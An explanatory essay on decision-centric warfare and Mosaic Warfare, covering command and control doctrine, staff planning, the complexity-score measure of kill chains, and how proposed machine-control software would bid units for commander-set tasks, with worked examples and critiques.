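# Decision-Centric Warfare: Human Command with Machine Control

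## Command, control and the burden of information

Decision-centric warfare is an approach to fighting in which a force tries to win by making better and faster decisions than its enemy, and by making the enemy's decisions slower and worse. The force still destroys ships, aircraft and troops, as one means among others. In the best-known version, human command with machine control, people set the tasks and approve the plans, while software works out which units should carry them out and manages the execution. Most of the vocabulary comes from the way military staffs have planned and run operations since the nineteenth century, and the case for the machines rests on claims about where that way of working fails.

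### Command and control

Command is the authority to decide what a force will do, and responsibility for the result. Control is directing and monitoring the force so that it carries out the commander's decisions. Suppose a government orders a naval commander to keep a strait open to merchant ships for a month, against an enemy with mines, small fast boats and missiles ashore. The commander decides that fuel tankers get escorts before container ships, and that clearing the northern channel is worth the risk to a minehunter and its crew. These are acts of command, and the commander is responsible if the minehunter sinks. Control includes assigning a frigate to a convoy, passing on the order, tracking the frigate's position and sending another when its engine fails. In practice, a staff does most of this work.

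American doctrine, the official guidance on how forces should operate, usually treats command and control (C2) as a single function. The U.S. Army's *Mission Command* (2019) and the U.S. Air Force's *Command and Control* (2025) both define it as a designated commander's exercise of authority and direction over assigned forces to accomplish a mission. Definitions of the separate words vary more. *Re-Envisioning Command and Control* (McDowell, Novoseller et al., 2024), an Army Research Laboratory paper, describes control as monitoring and influencing action through direction, feedback and communication. The U.S. Air Force defines control as the authority to employ forces. When the crew of a radar aircraft "controls" fighters in the everyday sense, the Air Force calls it battle management.

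The choice of definition changes what "machine control" means. Under the laboratory's definition, the one used in the hybrid model, it means software that directs and tracks units on a commander's behalf. Under the Air Force's, it would mean software that holds delegated authority over those units, which is a far bolder proposal.

### How a staff plans by hand

A course of action (COA) is a candidate plan: which units do what, where, when and how to accomplish a task. The U.S. Army's method for producing several of these, choosing one and turning it into orders is the military decision-making process, which has seven steps. A staff with the strait to plan for would go through them roughly like this:

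1. Receipt of the mission. The order arrives. The staff collects charts, intelligence and the state of its own units, and the commander decides how much of the available time can go on planning.
2. Mission analysis. The staff works out what the order actually demands. Nobody wrote "clear the mines", but a strait full of mines is not open.
3. COA development. Planners draft several candidates: escort every convoy, or patrol the whole strait continuously, or attack the missile launchers ashore first and send the ships through afterwards.
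4. COA analysis. The staff plays each plan through move by move, with an officer acting for the enemy.
5. COA comparison. The staff sets the plans side by side and scores them against agreed criteria.
6. COA approval. The commander picks one, perhaps after changing it or merging two.
7. Orders. The staff writes the orders and sends them out, and each subordinate headquarters starts planning its own part.

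Marine Corps University's teaching page *COA War Game* lists five minimum standards a draft plan must meet before anyone adopts it: it must be suitable, feasible, acceptable, distinguishable and complete.

| Test | Question | A strait plan that fails |
|---|---|---|
| Suitable | Would it accomplish the mission? | Sinks many fast boats but leaves the mines in place |
| Feasible | Does the force have the time, ships and supplies? | Needs twelve minehunters when the force has four |
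| Acceptable | Is the result worth the probable cost and risk? | Opens the strait but loses half the escorts |
| Distinguishable | Does it differ in substance from the other candidates? | Repeats the convoy plan with a later sailing time |
| Complete | Does it cover the whole task, from start to finish? | Clears the channel but assigns nobody to keep it clear |

Distinguishability, unlike the other four tests, applies to the set of plans and not to any single plan. If the plans are three versions of one idea, the commander has no real choice. Plans that pass all five tests must then meet criteria that the commander picks for the occasion. Marine Corps University's examples include limits on casualties, speed, logistics and political considerations. Two sound plans for the strait may differ only in that one is quicker and the other would lose fewer lives. Nobody can calculate which is better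 until someone has decided how to weigh a day's delay against lives lost, and that decision is part of command.

McDowell and colleagues describe current practice as linear and time-consuming, with many steps. The Center for Army Lessons Learned warns that errors from the early steps cause more and more trouble as planning continues. A staff that overlooks the missiles ashore during mission analysis, for example, will go on to draft, play through and compare three plans that all ignore them. Some of the weakness comes from lack of practice, which better training would presumably fix without new software. The U.S. Army's *Military Decision-Making Process*, a handbook for staffs, was written to reverse poor trends that the Army saw in its training exercises, and it likens the method to a crew-served weapon, which takes time and training to master.

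Slow planning also has benefits. McDowell and colleagues support using artificial intelligence in planning, but they argue that repetition, group discussion and restating ideas in several forms evolved because they give commanders and staffs under stress enough shared understanding and trust to work toward the same goal. They add that attempts to introduce new technology often aim to replace these features. A staff that has spent a day arguing over three plans knows why the chosen one took the form it did, and can adapt it if a frigate breaks down.

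### Speed and delegation

The usual account of why speed matters comes from John Boyd, a U.S. Air Force colonel, who described decision-making as a repeating cycle of observing, orienting, deciding and acting (the OODA loop). In the strait, the staff observes when a patrol aircraft's radar picks up six boats leaving a harbour. It orients by comparing the six dots with what it knows of local fishing and the enemy's habits, and concluding that a raid is under way. The commander decides to send helicopters, the helicopters act, and whatever the boats do next starts another round. A side that completes the cycle faster can act while its opponent is still interpreting the previous situation, so the opponent's response fits circumstances that no longer exist.

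Simonetti and Tripodi (2020), in *Automation and the Future of Command and Control*, note that Marine Corps doctrine uses Boyd's cycle as the basic sequence of command and control. They expect new technology to greatly speed up observing, orienting and acting, while deciding will still need human judgement and experience. If so, the human decision will take up a growing share of the cycle's total time. The U.S. Air Force teaches a similar cycle (understand, visualise, decide, direct) and says the advantage comes from consistently making appropriate decisions faster than the opponent. The decisions must be appropriate as well as fast, because a staff that quickly misreads the six dots will sink a fishing fleet.

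A kill chain is narrower than Boyd's cycle. It is the linked series of sensing, deciding and acting that produces an effect on a target. If the target is a missile launcher on the coast, a drone finds it, an analyst confirms what it is, an officer approves the strike, an aircraft fires, and the drone returns to check the result. The launcher survives if the drone loses its data link or the officer is asleep, however good the other steps were.

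One person cannot run many such chains at once. Span of control is the number of subordinates or units that one commander can direct effectively, and military hierarchies exist largely to keep it manageable. An admiral directs a few captains, who direct everyone else. Hierarchy alone does not help much if every captain must ask permission for every move. Mission command addresses this by having the commander tell subordinates the purpose and leave them to choose the method.

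The U.S. Army traces mission command to the reforms that followed Napoleon's defeat of the Prussian army at Jena. The reformers realised that officers in the field often understood a battle better than the general staff did, and would respond better to sudden threats and opportunities if they could act on what they saw. The German army wrote the resulting system, *Auftragstaktik*, into its drill regulation in 1888. Under this system, a commander gave a subordinate a clear goal, the resources to reach it and a time limit. The subordinate planned the rest, and could depart from earlier instructions if the situation called for it. American regulations of 1905 stated that "an order should not trespass on the province of the subordinate." In the strait, the captain of the minehunters would receive an order to clear the northern channel by Friday, and would choose the search pattern without asking.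 The captain could also carry on if the enemy jammed the radio.

Practice is more mixed than the principle. The U.S. Air Force made mission command the central tenet of airpower only in 2021. Its 2025 doctrine promotes delegating control to subordinate commanders, but still names centralised control from a theatre-level operations centre as the preferred method. Simonetti and Tripodi think technology also encourages centralisation, because commanders who can watch a squad in real time from headquarters are constantly tempted to direct it. They compare the change to a coach becoming a chess player. More information at the top therefore does not by itself improve control, and may only increase interference.

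### The information problem

The problem of complexity or overload in command and control consists of three difficulties, and a force can suffer from any one without the others. People who want machines in command and control tend to speak of them as a single problem.

The most familiar burden is too much data. The Maven Smart System, the Pentagon's data and targeting platform, combines intelligence reports, drone video, satellite images and maps, and U.S. forces have used it to find targets in Iran. American officials say that it processes about 6 million pages of text a day, as Terrill reported for Military Times in October 2026. At two minutes a page, 25,000 people would each have to read for eight hours to get through one day's text.

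The figure comes from the officials themselves and covers a system used across the services rather than the load on any single headquarters. It also counts every page the software processed, including those nobody needed to read. If only one page in a thousand matters, 25 readers could get through those 6,000 pages in a day, provided they knew which ones to read. The difficulty is therefore mostly in sorting, and filters, search and summaries are the natural remedies. A headquarters can also go from too much information to too little without warning. McDowell and colleagues expect future staffs to combine many streams of real-time information while the enemy disrupts their communications, so a headquarters overloaded with reports in the morning could be cut off from its own ships by noon.

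Having too little time is a different problem from having too much information. A ship's crew with one clear radar track of an incoming missile has almost no data to read but still has very little time to respond. McDowell and colleagues expect that headquarters staffs will have to complete the planning process in ever shorter periods to exploit brief openings. This is a plausible assumption about future battlefields, but not a measured result. Some of the remedies are organisational and don't require a computer. The U.S. Air Force describes "conditions-based authorities", permissions that a commander approves in advance, often for a limited period. A frigate captain who already has permission to fire on any armed boat that comes within a set distance of the convoy saves the time needed to request it.

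The last difficulty, too many possible combinations of units, would remain even if the staff had short, accurate reports and a free week. If ten units are each given one of four tasks, there are 4 to the power of 10, or 1,048,576, possible assignments. A staff that examined one a minute, day and night, would need about two years. With twenty units the number passes a trillion, even before considering routes, timing or fuel. Planners cope by leaving most of the combinations unexamined. They discard the absurd ones at a glance, rely on patterns they know, and draft three plans. As a result, they may miss a good plan of an unfamiliar kind.

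Hinote (2024), in *Reimagining Command and Control with Human-Machine Teams*, argues for using machines because they can optimise across hundreds of variables, where people can only settle for something satisfactory. Hinote, a retired Air Force lieutenant general, is an advocate, but he also expects the machines to generate some junk. How much the wider search is worth is an open question that cannot be settled by the arithmetic. The search gains very little if the best three plans that an experienced staff thinks of are nearly as good as the best of the million, but it could gain a great deal if the enemy has prepared for exactly those three.

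A remedy for one of these difficulties may do nothing for another, or make it worse. Software that reads reports still leaves a million assignments to consider. If the reports give the wrong location for the minefield, software that searches those assignments will quickly plan a route around the wrong place. Permissions given in advance save time but weaken coordination, since two captains, each acting within his authority, may both count on the same helicopter.

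## The argument for decision-centric warfare

When a force has a million possible assignments, it is hard for its staff to choose one and for the enemy to predict which is coming. Decision-centric warfare began with the idea that a force could make prediction much harder for the enemy while using software to keep its own choices manageable.

### From mosaic tiles to optionality

DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, announced the idea in August 2017 under the name Mosaic Warfare. DARPA's *Strategic Technology Office Outlines Vision for “Mosaic Warfare”* (2017) argued that advanced satellites, stealth aircraft and precision weapons gave the United States less of an advantage than before, because other countries could obtain comparable technology, often commercially. Some new military systems also took so long to develop that they risked being obsolete on delivery. DARPA proposed linking many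 cheaper and simpler systems on demand, so that an enemy could destroy several without stopping the rest.

Tom Burns, who ran the DARPA office responsible for mosaic warfare, and his deputy Dan Patt coined the name, according to *DARPA Tiles Together a Vision of Mosaic Warfare* (Magnuson, 2018). Burns compared existing weapons to jigsaw pieces, which fit one place in one picture, whereas a tile can go anywhere in a mosaic. In one example, four F-16 fighters meet four enemy fighters, and the commander sends four fairly cheap drones ahead, each with a different weapon or sensor. The enemy must then make sense of eight aircraft instead of four. Breaking Defense (2019) reported that Timothy Grayson, Burns's successor, wanted commanders to be able to choose their mix of forces as close as possible to the time of need.

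Patt later joined the Center for Strategic and Budgetary Assessments (CSBA), a Washington think tank, where he worked with Bryan Clark, a former submariner, and Harrison Schramm, an operations researcher. In a 2019 essay, the three presented Mosaic Warfare as one way to carry out what they called "Decision Maneuver", and paired the new force with human command and machine control. *Mosaic Warfare* (Clark, Patt and Schramm, 2020) set out the theory most fully and tried it in three wargames. DARPA, which invented the concept, paid for this main assessment of it, and one of the two people who named the concept was an author. Clark, Patt and Schramm do not claim to have proved that it works. A 2021 Hudson Institute report recast the goal as an advantage in "optionality", the number and variety of workable courses of action a side still has open. Clark made much the same case to a Japanese defence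 symposium that December in *The Emergence of Decision-Centric Warfare*.

A disaggregated force spreads its functions over many simple units, whereas most warships, combat aircraft and army formations today carry their own sensors, command equipment and weapons. Clark and colleagues suggest replacing a group of three destroyers with one frigate and several uncrewed vessels, or replacing some fighters with drones and missiles that a single crewed fighter directs. Simpler equipment should also be easier to update. The United States took 30 years to develop the F-22 fighter, and in that time the Soviet and then the Russian armed forces introduced six generations of air defences.

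They would keep most of the existing fleet. For their wargames, they assumed that about $100 billion of the roughly $2.3 trillion they projected for all procurement from 2019 to 2035 would go to the new units. Small vessels and drones often cannot travel far or stay out long, so larger ships would still have to carry and supply many of them.

### Attrition, manoeuvre and networks

An admiral who relied on attrition to open the strait would sink boats and destroy launchers until the enemy had too few left to fight. One who relied on manoeuvre would strike whatever lets the enemy's forces work together, such as the headquarters that coordinates the raids, so that the surviving boats arrive late, in ones and twos. Clark and colleagues call decision-centric warfare a variation on manoeuvre. It aims to present the enemy with dilemmas, which they define as situations where every feasible choice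 looks bad. For example, the boats might have to choose between staying together, which makes them easy for aircraft to find, and scattering, which lets the escorts deal with them one at a time.

Clark thinks Mosaic Warfare also goes beyond manoeuvre. Its planners design the force from the start to have more possible plans than the enemy, and they apply the same principle to strategy and to buying equipment before a war begins.

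In practice, it is hard to separate winning by confusion from winning by destruction. Clark and colleagues offer the convoy battles of the Second World War as a case of "virtual attrition", in which the Allies used deception, confusion and suppression to keep German submarines from reaching their targets. They argue that actual German losses were too small to stop the campaign. The example is weak because Germany withdrew its submarines from the North Atlantic convoy routes in May 1943 after losing too many of them. Clark also accepts that a government fighting for its survival is more likely to turn to attrition, and that the lethality and toughness of individual units could then matter as much as information. An enemy with enough at stake could therefore force a decision-centric side into a war for which small, expendable units are less suited.

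Network-centric warfare, which Arthur Cebrowski and John Garstka proposed in 1998, is the theory that Clark, Patt and Schramm most want to replace. They say it relied on theatre commanders who could see clearly across a wide area and talk to every unit in it. It sought to improve American decisions by centralising them, and did not focus on making the enemy's decisions worse. In their 2019 essay, Clark and colleagues dismissed the secure, worldwide common network as impractical. Even links that work can encourage the interference from headquarters that Simonetti and Tripodi describe. According to the Marine Corps Association's *Decentralized Decision Making*, such links have also left leaders always wanting more information.

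The case for decision-centric warfare depends on four claims. An enemy will see the force whatever it does, so the force should try to mislead the enemy about what it sees. Communications links will fail in battle, so commanders should control whichever units they can still reach. A side with many workable plans is harder to stop than a side with few. Only software can handle that many plans in time.

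### An enemy that sees but misunderstands

Clark and colleagues argue that commercial satellites, drones and other countries' sensors will make observation almost impossible to prevent. They therefore target the next step in Boyd's cycle, orientation, where the enemy works out what it is looking at. Suppose the enemy's radar in the strait shows nine vessels. If three are destroyers of a familiar type with familiar escorts, an experienced officer can guess the plan. If all nine are small uncrewed craft, any of which might be a sensor, a decoy or a message relay, the officer can see them just as clearly but cannot tell whether they are clearing mines or preparing an attack.

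But the enemy does not have to understand the vessels to sink them, and could fire at all nine. Clark and colleagues reply that attacking most of the force would use up weapons and studying it first would cause delay, so the enemy loses either way. How much it loses depends on what its weapons cost and how many it has. Firing at everything is reasonable for a side whose missiles cost less than the boats they hit, and Clark and colleagues also warn that China and Russia could use large volumes of precision weapons near their own coasts.

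The claim about observation is also stronger than the proposal requires. Clark and colleagues still want units to reduce their radio emissions and attack the enemy's sensors and command links, which would be pointless if nobody could hide anything. A vessel may need to disappear from radar for only an hour.

### Command that follows the links

In a network-centric design, planners decide who should command whom and then try to build communications to support that structure. Clark and colleagues reverse this order with context-centric C3 (command, control and communications), in which a commander directs whichever units they can communicate with at the time. The software leaves out units that are too hard to contact or are not needed for the task. If jamming splits the fleet in the strait, each half works under the senior officer it can still contact.

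*More than Half the Battle* (2021), from another think tank, the Center for New American Security (CNAS), supports the premise. It also argues that advantage depends on gathering and acting on information faster and more accurately than the opponent, but it does not assume that the systems for doing so will stay intact. CNAS wants American forces to give up on information dominance and seek "degradation dominance", which means working well enough with damaged systems while doing proportional damage to the enemy's.

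However, a force made of separate pieces looks like a poor choice if links are going to fail. A destroyer that loses every radio can still find a boat, decide to fire and hit it, while an uncrewed vessel that carries only a radar cannot act on what it finds without a link to other units. Clark and colleagues list independence from outside links as the main advantage of the self-contained ship or aircraft. They answer that each small unit needs to reach only one neighbour, which passes the message on, and that a network with several kinds of radio can route around a jammed frequency. A unit that receives no messages would carry on with its task and predict what the others were doing.

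This is plausible for short interruptions over short distances, but their wargames did not test it fully. The games included jamming but assumed that units with different radios could exchange data and that at least one unit in each force could periodically hear from its commander. The report calls interoperability a significant challenge. According to Magnuson, even the F-22 and the F-35A, the U.S. Air Force's most advanced fighters, could not share data without risking detection.

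### Counting the options

A side with more options is harder to stop because it can still act when the enemy blocks one plan. Clark and colleagues give the example of an enemy that plans to keep aircraft carriers away with ballistic missiles. A more disaggregated force could instead strike with drones and with missiles launched from submarines and uncrewed vessels. The enemy must then pay for defences against those as well, or accept the risk of not having them.

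They measure this by counting the different combinations of sensor, command node and effector (such as a weapon or jammer) that a group of units could form into a kill chain. The natural logarithm of that number is the group's complexity score. If every unit can share data with every other, the number of chains is the number of sensors times the number of command nodes times the number of effectors.

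An invented force of three ships, each with one sensor, one command node and one weapon, shows how the score behaves. If the ships cannot share data, each can complete only its own chain, so the force has 3 chains and scores ln 3, or 1.10. A disaggregated force of nine small units, with 4 sensors, 2 command nodes and 3 weapons, all able to share data, has 4 × 2 × 3 = 24 chains and scores 3.18. The higher score comes from sharing data, not from breaking up the ships. If the three original ships had compatible data links, any ship's sensor could feed any ship's command node and any ship's weapon, so the force would have 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 chains and score 3.30.

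| Force | Chains | Score | Chains after losing one unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three ships, no sharing | 3 | 1.10 | 2 |
| Nine small units, all sharing | 24 | 3.18 | 12 to 18 |
| Three ships, all sharing | 27 | 3.30 | 8 |
| Nine small units, no sharing | 0 | None | 0 |

All of the gain in this example comes from sharing data. The score therefore rewards interoperability as much as disaggregation, and a navy could begin to raise its score by improving its radios. Patt relied on the same arithmetic in telling Magnuson that connecting everything that senses to everything that can decide, and then to everything that can act, produces thousands of combinations. The number of combinations is the same whether the sensor and the weapon are on one ship or two.

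A disaggregated force also keeps more chains after a hit. One hit on a linked ship removes a sensor, a command node and a weapon, and cuts 27 chains to 8, while one hit on the small units leaves between 12 and 18. Small units may also be cheap enough to buy in larger numbers, which would increase the number of chains. The danger is that specialised units depend on their links. Without links, nine of them cannot complete any chains, while the three old-fashioned ships still have three, as the last row of the table shows.

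The logarithm means that each doubling of the number of chains adds the same amount, about 0.69. If the enemy thought every chain equally likely, the score would equal entropy, the standard measure of uncertainty in information theory. In practice, many combinations are useless because the sensor is on the wrong side of an island or the weapon is out of range, and an enemy who knows that can ignore them. The score is therefore best read as an upper limit on how much confusion the choice of chain could cause. In the CSBA wargames, the Mosaic forces scored far higher than the traditional ones, but the enemy followed a script, so nobody learned whether the extra complexity worsened an opponent's decisions.

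### What options cost the side that has them

The combinations of units that confuse the enemy also make the force harder for its own commander to manage. Clark and colleagues concede that commanders and staffs would struggle to control a disaggregated force with today's methods. Even with the software, a commander needs time to choose which units to offer for a task and to review the proposed plans, and meanwhile units may move out of position, lose contact or sink. Clark and colleagues expect this delay to be much shorter than in ordinary planning, and suggest that the trouble caused to the enemy could outweigh it. Because the enemy in their study was scripted, they could measure only one side of that comparison.

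A disaggregated force also has a political drawback. Allies and enemies have learned over decades what an aircraft carrier off the coast means. Clark and colleagues admit that enemy leaders might take a scattered and unfamiliar force for the prelude to an attack, or for a sign of weakness, and strike first in either case. Allies might see a lack of resolve and act on their own. Clark and colleagues propose mixing traditional and disaggregated units in the forces stationed closest to a potential enemy. The traditional ships would reassure everyone in peacetime and withdraw if war came, while the small units fought.

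This helps with day-to-day deployments but much less in a crisis. Clark and colleagues suggest, for example, that if the United States were busy with a conflict in the East China Sea, its forces in the Persian Gulf could bring in more disaggregated units to make Iranian leaders less sure of success. That uncertainty might deter Iran, but they also warn that uncertainty of this kind could make an opponent think an attack is being prepared. They offer no way to tell beforehand how the other side will interpret it.

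### Keeping options open or committing early

Having many options is of little use to a commander who gives them up at once. The Hudson Institute contrasts optionality with what it calls forecast-centric planning, in which a commander picks the plan most likely to succeed, starts it promptly and releases everything else to other missions. This is efficient but limits what the commander can do later. Under an optionality strategy, the commander waits until the last possible moment to make choices that rule out other options, and hides some capabilities to reveal when the first plans fail.

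To compare the two approaches, suppose there is a 60 percent chance that the enemy's launchers are north of the strait and a 40 percent chance that they are south of it. A commander who strikes north now succeeds 60 percent of the time. One who holds the aircraft back for a day will receive a drone report that is right 90 percent of the time, but there is a 20 percent chance that the launchers fire first. Waiting then succeeds 0.9 × 0.8 = 72 percent of the time, and is the better choice. If the drone report is right only 70 percent of the time, waiting succeeds 0.7 × 0.8 = 56 percent of the time, and striking north immediately is better.

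Waiting therefore makes sense when better information is coming and the enemy cannot do much with the delay. It also ties up aircraft that might be useful elsewhere, a drawback the example omits. The advice to wait can be reconciled with the advice to decide faster than the enemy if planning is quick. A staff that needs a day to write orders must choose by Thursday for an attack on Friday, whereas one that needs ten minutes can choose on Friday morning.

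Optionality can also mean picking a plan that seems less likely to succeed. Clark and colleagues accept that some unfamiliar plans will have a lower estimated chance of success than standard ones, but argue that they may do better in practice because the enemy does not expect them. This is sensible up to a point, but someone could use the same argument to defend almost any bad plan, unless the estimate already includes the enemy's likely response.

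### Why the argument needs software

Clark expects staffs facing a growing range of plans to fall back on doctrine and habit, which an enemy can predict. He and his co-authors think mission command makes this worse, because a junior officer cut off from headquarters has the authority to improvise but no planning staff, and so is likely to do what the manual teaches.

Much of the need for software comes from the force design. A navy that breaks three ships into thirty pieces has far more combinations to search, and only a computer can search them. This does not make the design wrong, but the arguments for disaggregation and machine control depend on each other. If the software turns out to be poor, the navy will have a more complex force without the means to use that complexity.

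Delegation is the obvious alternative, and it had some support in the wargames, where the traditional team narrowed the gap in the number of simultaneous actions when it trusted subordinates to do more of their own planning. Advocates would rather combine delegation with decision support tools. According to the Hudson Institute's *DoD's JADC2 Strategy Should Empower Mission Command*, these tools give junior leaders more options and are already useful while still in development. If so, the software would give a lieutenant the kind of support an admiral gets from a staff.

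In its report on optionality, the Hudson Institute warns that an enemy could use feints and probes to mislead a system that learns without supervision, by letting certain plans appear to succeed. The system would then keep recommending plans that work only when the enemy allows it. The same trick can fool a human staff, but if all of a fleet's commanders use one program, it could mislead them all at once.

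### Too little information or too much

Advocates of this software give two different reasons for it. The first is that commanders will have too little information. In the 2020 report, Clark and colleagues expect jamming and confusion, and want software that helps an isolated commander assemble whatever force is still in contact. Later advocates more often argue that there is too much information. Matei and Reed (2025), in *Mission Command’s Asymmetric Advantage Through AI-Driven Data Management*, want artificial intelligence to condense data from many sources in the field and distil it into concise guidance for the units at the front. The 6 million pages a day that officials attribute to the Maven Smart System fit this second reason.

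Each reason calls for a different product. If information is scarce, the software has to run on the ship, because the link to a distant data centre may be down. It must track which units are in reach, estimate where the silent ones have gone, and plan from reports that are incomplete and perhaps false. It would typically fail by assigning high confidence to a plan based on a position that is six hours old. If information is plentiful, the software has to sort and summarise, and it can run on large servers far from the fighting. It would typically fail by leaving out an important report. A buyer could test the planning software by cutting its links, and the summarising software by hiding an important page among thousands.

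The confusion has practical consequences. In 2019 Clark and colleagues criticised Project Maven, the Pentagon's early effort to interpret images with artificial intelligence, because it made existing work faster and more accurate without changing how anyone planned or fought. The Hudson Institute similarly argues that Combined and Joint All-Domain Command and Control, the Pentagon's effort to connect units across the services, was designed to deliver fire efficiently and that its architecture has to be defined in advance, which limits the options it can offer.

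A commentary in War on the Rocks describes how "decision advantage" shrank to just finding and destroying targets quickly, and criticises the Pentagon for modernising control while neglecting command. That criticism also partly applies to the decision-centric proposal, since better machine control does not by itself help a commander decide what is worth doing.

### The Chinese and Russian concepts

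Part of the argument's urgency comes from the Hudson Institute's conclusion that America's rivals have already adopted decision-centric warfare. Clark and colleagues write that under China's concept, system destruction warfare, Chinese forces would attack the essential components and communications links of an American force so that ships and aircraft that still work individually can no longer work together. Russia's concept is called new generation warfare. Clark describes both concepts as combining false information with electronic and physical attacks on an opponent's information, while military and paramilitary forces isolate or attack targets without giving the United States a pretext for large-scale retaliation.

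Clark relies on a 2018 RAND study by Jeff Engstrom for the details of China's concept and a 2020 article by James Derleth for Russia's. Calling both concepts "decision-centric" goes further, and other American analysis only partly supports it. A decision-centric force has to improve its own decisions as well as disrupt its opponent's. CNAS describes Chinese and Russian command as highly centralised and directive, which is close to the opposite of context-centric C3. Clark and colleagues likewise call the Chinese military's networks relatively inflexible, and count on Mosaic Warfare to exploit that. On this evidence, China and Russia share decision-centric warfare's interest in disrupting an opponent's decisions, but they don't make their own decisions in the way it proposes.

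The Russian case also looks weaker now. Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, two months after Clark's symposium, and fought much of the war by attrition. Clark had allowed for attrition when a government's survival is at stake, but the invasion suggests a wider exception, since an attacker whose quick plan fails may keep fighting with whatever it has.

The Chinese concept supports the argument better as a threat than as a model. To attack the essential parts of a force, an attacker must know which parts those are. A fleet that can move essential functions between vessels makes them harder to identify, as long as its links survive the attack.

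## How human command with machine control works

Clark and colleagues describe in detail how a commander and a machine control system would divide the work. They cover both the system they hope the Pentagon will build and a simplified version that players in their wargames used by typing orders into a text window. Both versions follow the same steps, but the simplified one could not simulate a battle to check its own plans.

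### Writing the task orders

Suppose an aircraft crashes near the strait in the first week of the operation, and its crew survive. The admiral decides to search for the crew while still watching the strait for raids, and to give the search priority. This decision is an act of command, and the software plays no part in it. Only the superiors who ordered the operation can overrule the admiral.

The admiral then writes a task order for each task. In the wargames, a task order gave the task's nature, context, place, timing and priority, and the risk the commander would accept. The order for the search might read: find two aircrew within ten miles of the northern headland before dark, first priority, loss of an uncrewed aircraft acceptable. The admiral also selects an estimate of the enemy's size and effectiveness.

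Task orders, like mission command orders, specify what to do but not how, but they go to software instead of a person. A captain ordered to find the crew before dark will probably guess that the enemy is searching too, and will hurry if boats appear at noon. Software uses only the deadline unless someone has also entered the reason for it. A wrong estimate of the enemy can do similar damage. If the admiral enters ten boats and there are thirty, the system could send too few ships and still give the plan a high score.

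### Choosing the units

The system lists the units it can contact, and the admiral chooses which of them to make available. For example, the admiral might hold back a helicopter in case a convoy needs it. Adding a unit is harder because, in Clark and colleagues' design, the software has already excluded units it classified as out of reach or unnecessary.

The software therefore selects units before the commander does, and the commander cannot object to leaving out units they never see. It is also hard to know which units a task requires before anyone has a plan for it. The unexpected combinations that Clark and colleagues hope for may depend on units that looked irrelevant. Showing the commander which units were omitted, and why, would solve much of this problem.

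### Bidding for tasks

The system then queries every available unit about how well it could support each task within the limits of the task order. The reply includes the unit's position, speed, equipment, condition and likelihood of success. Clark and colleagues call these replies "bids", though no money is involved, and compare the process to a ride-hailing app, which picks a driver who has a suitable car and can reach the passenger quickly.

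Unlike a ride-hailing trip, which needs only one car, an attack on a missile launcher may need a drone to find the launcher, a ship to direct the attack and an aircraft to fire. The value of the drone's bid depends on which ships and aircraft are free, so the system has to evaluate combinations of units as well as single units.

In the wargames, the system assigned units to tasks in order of priority. It then presented three courses of action (COAs), each covering all the tasks the commander had set for the next two to six hours.

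### How much the ranking settles

A system that assigns units strictly in order of priority can assign them badly. In this illustrative example, the admiral has two aircraft. Aircraft X has a 0.9 probability of finding the crew and a 0.7 probability of watching the strait successfully. For aircraft Y, the probabilities are 0.8 and 0.2. The crew are the first priority and X is better at finding them, so the system sends X to search and leaves Y to watch the strait.

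| Outcome | X searches, Y watches | Y searches, X watches |
|---|---|---|
| Crew found | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| Strait watched | 0.20 | 0.70 |
| Both succeed | 0.18 | 0.56 |
| Neither succeeds | 0.08 | 0.06 |

If the two tasks succeed or fail independently, the system's plan achieves both with probability 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18. The reverse plan achieves both with probability 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56, about three times as often. The same storm might spoil both tasks, but the reverse plan would still be more likely to achieve both. The system's plan achieves both at most 20 percent of the time, because Y succeeds at the watch only that often. The reverse plan achieves both at least 50 percent of the time, because its chances of failure, 0.2 and 0.3, add up to only 0.5.

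Whether the reverse plan is better depends on how much more the commander values finding the crew than watching the strait. The plan lowers the crew's chance of rescue by 10 percentage points and raises the chance of a successful watch by 50. An admiral who considers finding the crew more than five times as important as watching the strait should still send X to the search. But the ranking shows only that the crew come first, not by how much. A system that follows the ranking strictly will accept any loss on the second task for the slightest gain on the first.

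The admiral's ranking therefore determines the plan in this case. If the watch came first, the system would send X to the strait and Y to the search. An admiral who cares most about the crew but prefers this second plan could get it by ranking the search below the watch, but using the risk entry in the task order would be more honest. If the admiral accepts a 0.8 chance of finding the crew, both aircraft are good enough for the search, and the system could save X for the harder job. Clark and colleagues' design allows this, because they count efficiency as part of a good bid and want the system to fit each force to the commander's tolerance for risk.

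Clark and colleagues expect the full system to examine every combination, but a more thorough search would not solve the problem by itself. This example has only two combinations, and the software could list both instantly. To recommend one, it would need information on how much of the first task the admiral would trade for the second.

To notice the better plan, the admiral would need to see the chance of success for each task separately, and the best assignment that the ranking ruled out. One line would be enough to show that sending Y to the search lowers the crew's chance from 0.9 to 0.8 and raises the watch's from 0.2 to 0.7. The players in the wargames instead relied on a "figure of merit" to choose between plans. This single number combined the force's effectiveness against the enemy with how well the plan met the task orders, but Clark and colleagues caution that it did not truly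 measure the force's capability. It also does not show the trade-off between the two tasks. Offering three plans does not help if all three send X to the search, because they would fail the staff planner's test that plans should differ in substance.

### Approving a plan or running it again

The commander and staff check the proposed plans against their strategy and their orders from above. Software might produce plans for fifty tasks in a minute, but someone still has to read them, and Clark and colleagues point out that this review limits how many tasks one commander can handle.

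If no plan is acceptable, the commander changes the task orders and runs the system again. In the wargames, players had no other remedy and could not write their own plans, because Clark and colleagues wanted to keep them from returning to familiar tactics that an enemy could predict. In ordinary staff planning, a commander can alter a plan or merge two of them. Under the wargame rule, an admiral who wants Y to search for the crew cannot assign it directly, and must change the priority, risk or available units until the software assigns it.

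For the first real systems, Clark and colleagues describe a looser arrangement in which commanders could adjust plans before issuing orders. That seems more sensible when a commander knows exactly what is wrong, as with the two aircraft, even if commanders return to some old habits. Repeated runs also take time, which Clark and colleagues accept would reduce the advantage in speed.

A commander can learn by running the system again with different inputs. Players could change their estimate of the enemy, their preference for crewed or uncrewed units, and the amount of reconnaissance they wanted, and see how the plans changed. If the commander doubles the estimated number of enemy boats and the plan stays the same, either the plan is robust or the software gives too little weight to the enemy. The commander can then ask the staff to find out which.

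Players also asked for explanations that the simplified system could not give. They wanted to know what communications a plan would need, what communications the system predicted would be available, how the units would move and work together, and how much each unit contributed. A commander who doesn't know why a plan includes a small relay drone may send it elsewhere and break the plan. In the aircraft example, an explanation of each unit's contribution would show that the search hardly depends on X, but the admiral would still need to know how much good X could do over the strait.

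### Issuing orders and reporting back

Once the commander approves a plan, human staff send the orders to the units. In later versions, the system sends them. The units can still refine their own tactics. Clark and colleagues note that more capable units would allow a simpler central system, just as a driver who knows the local streets can avoid traffic without detailed directions from a navigation app.

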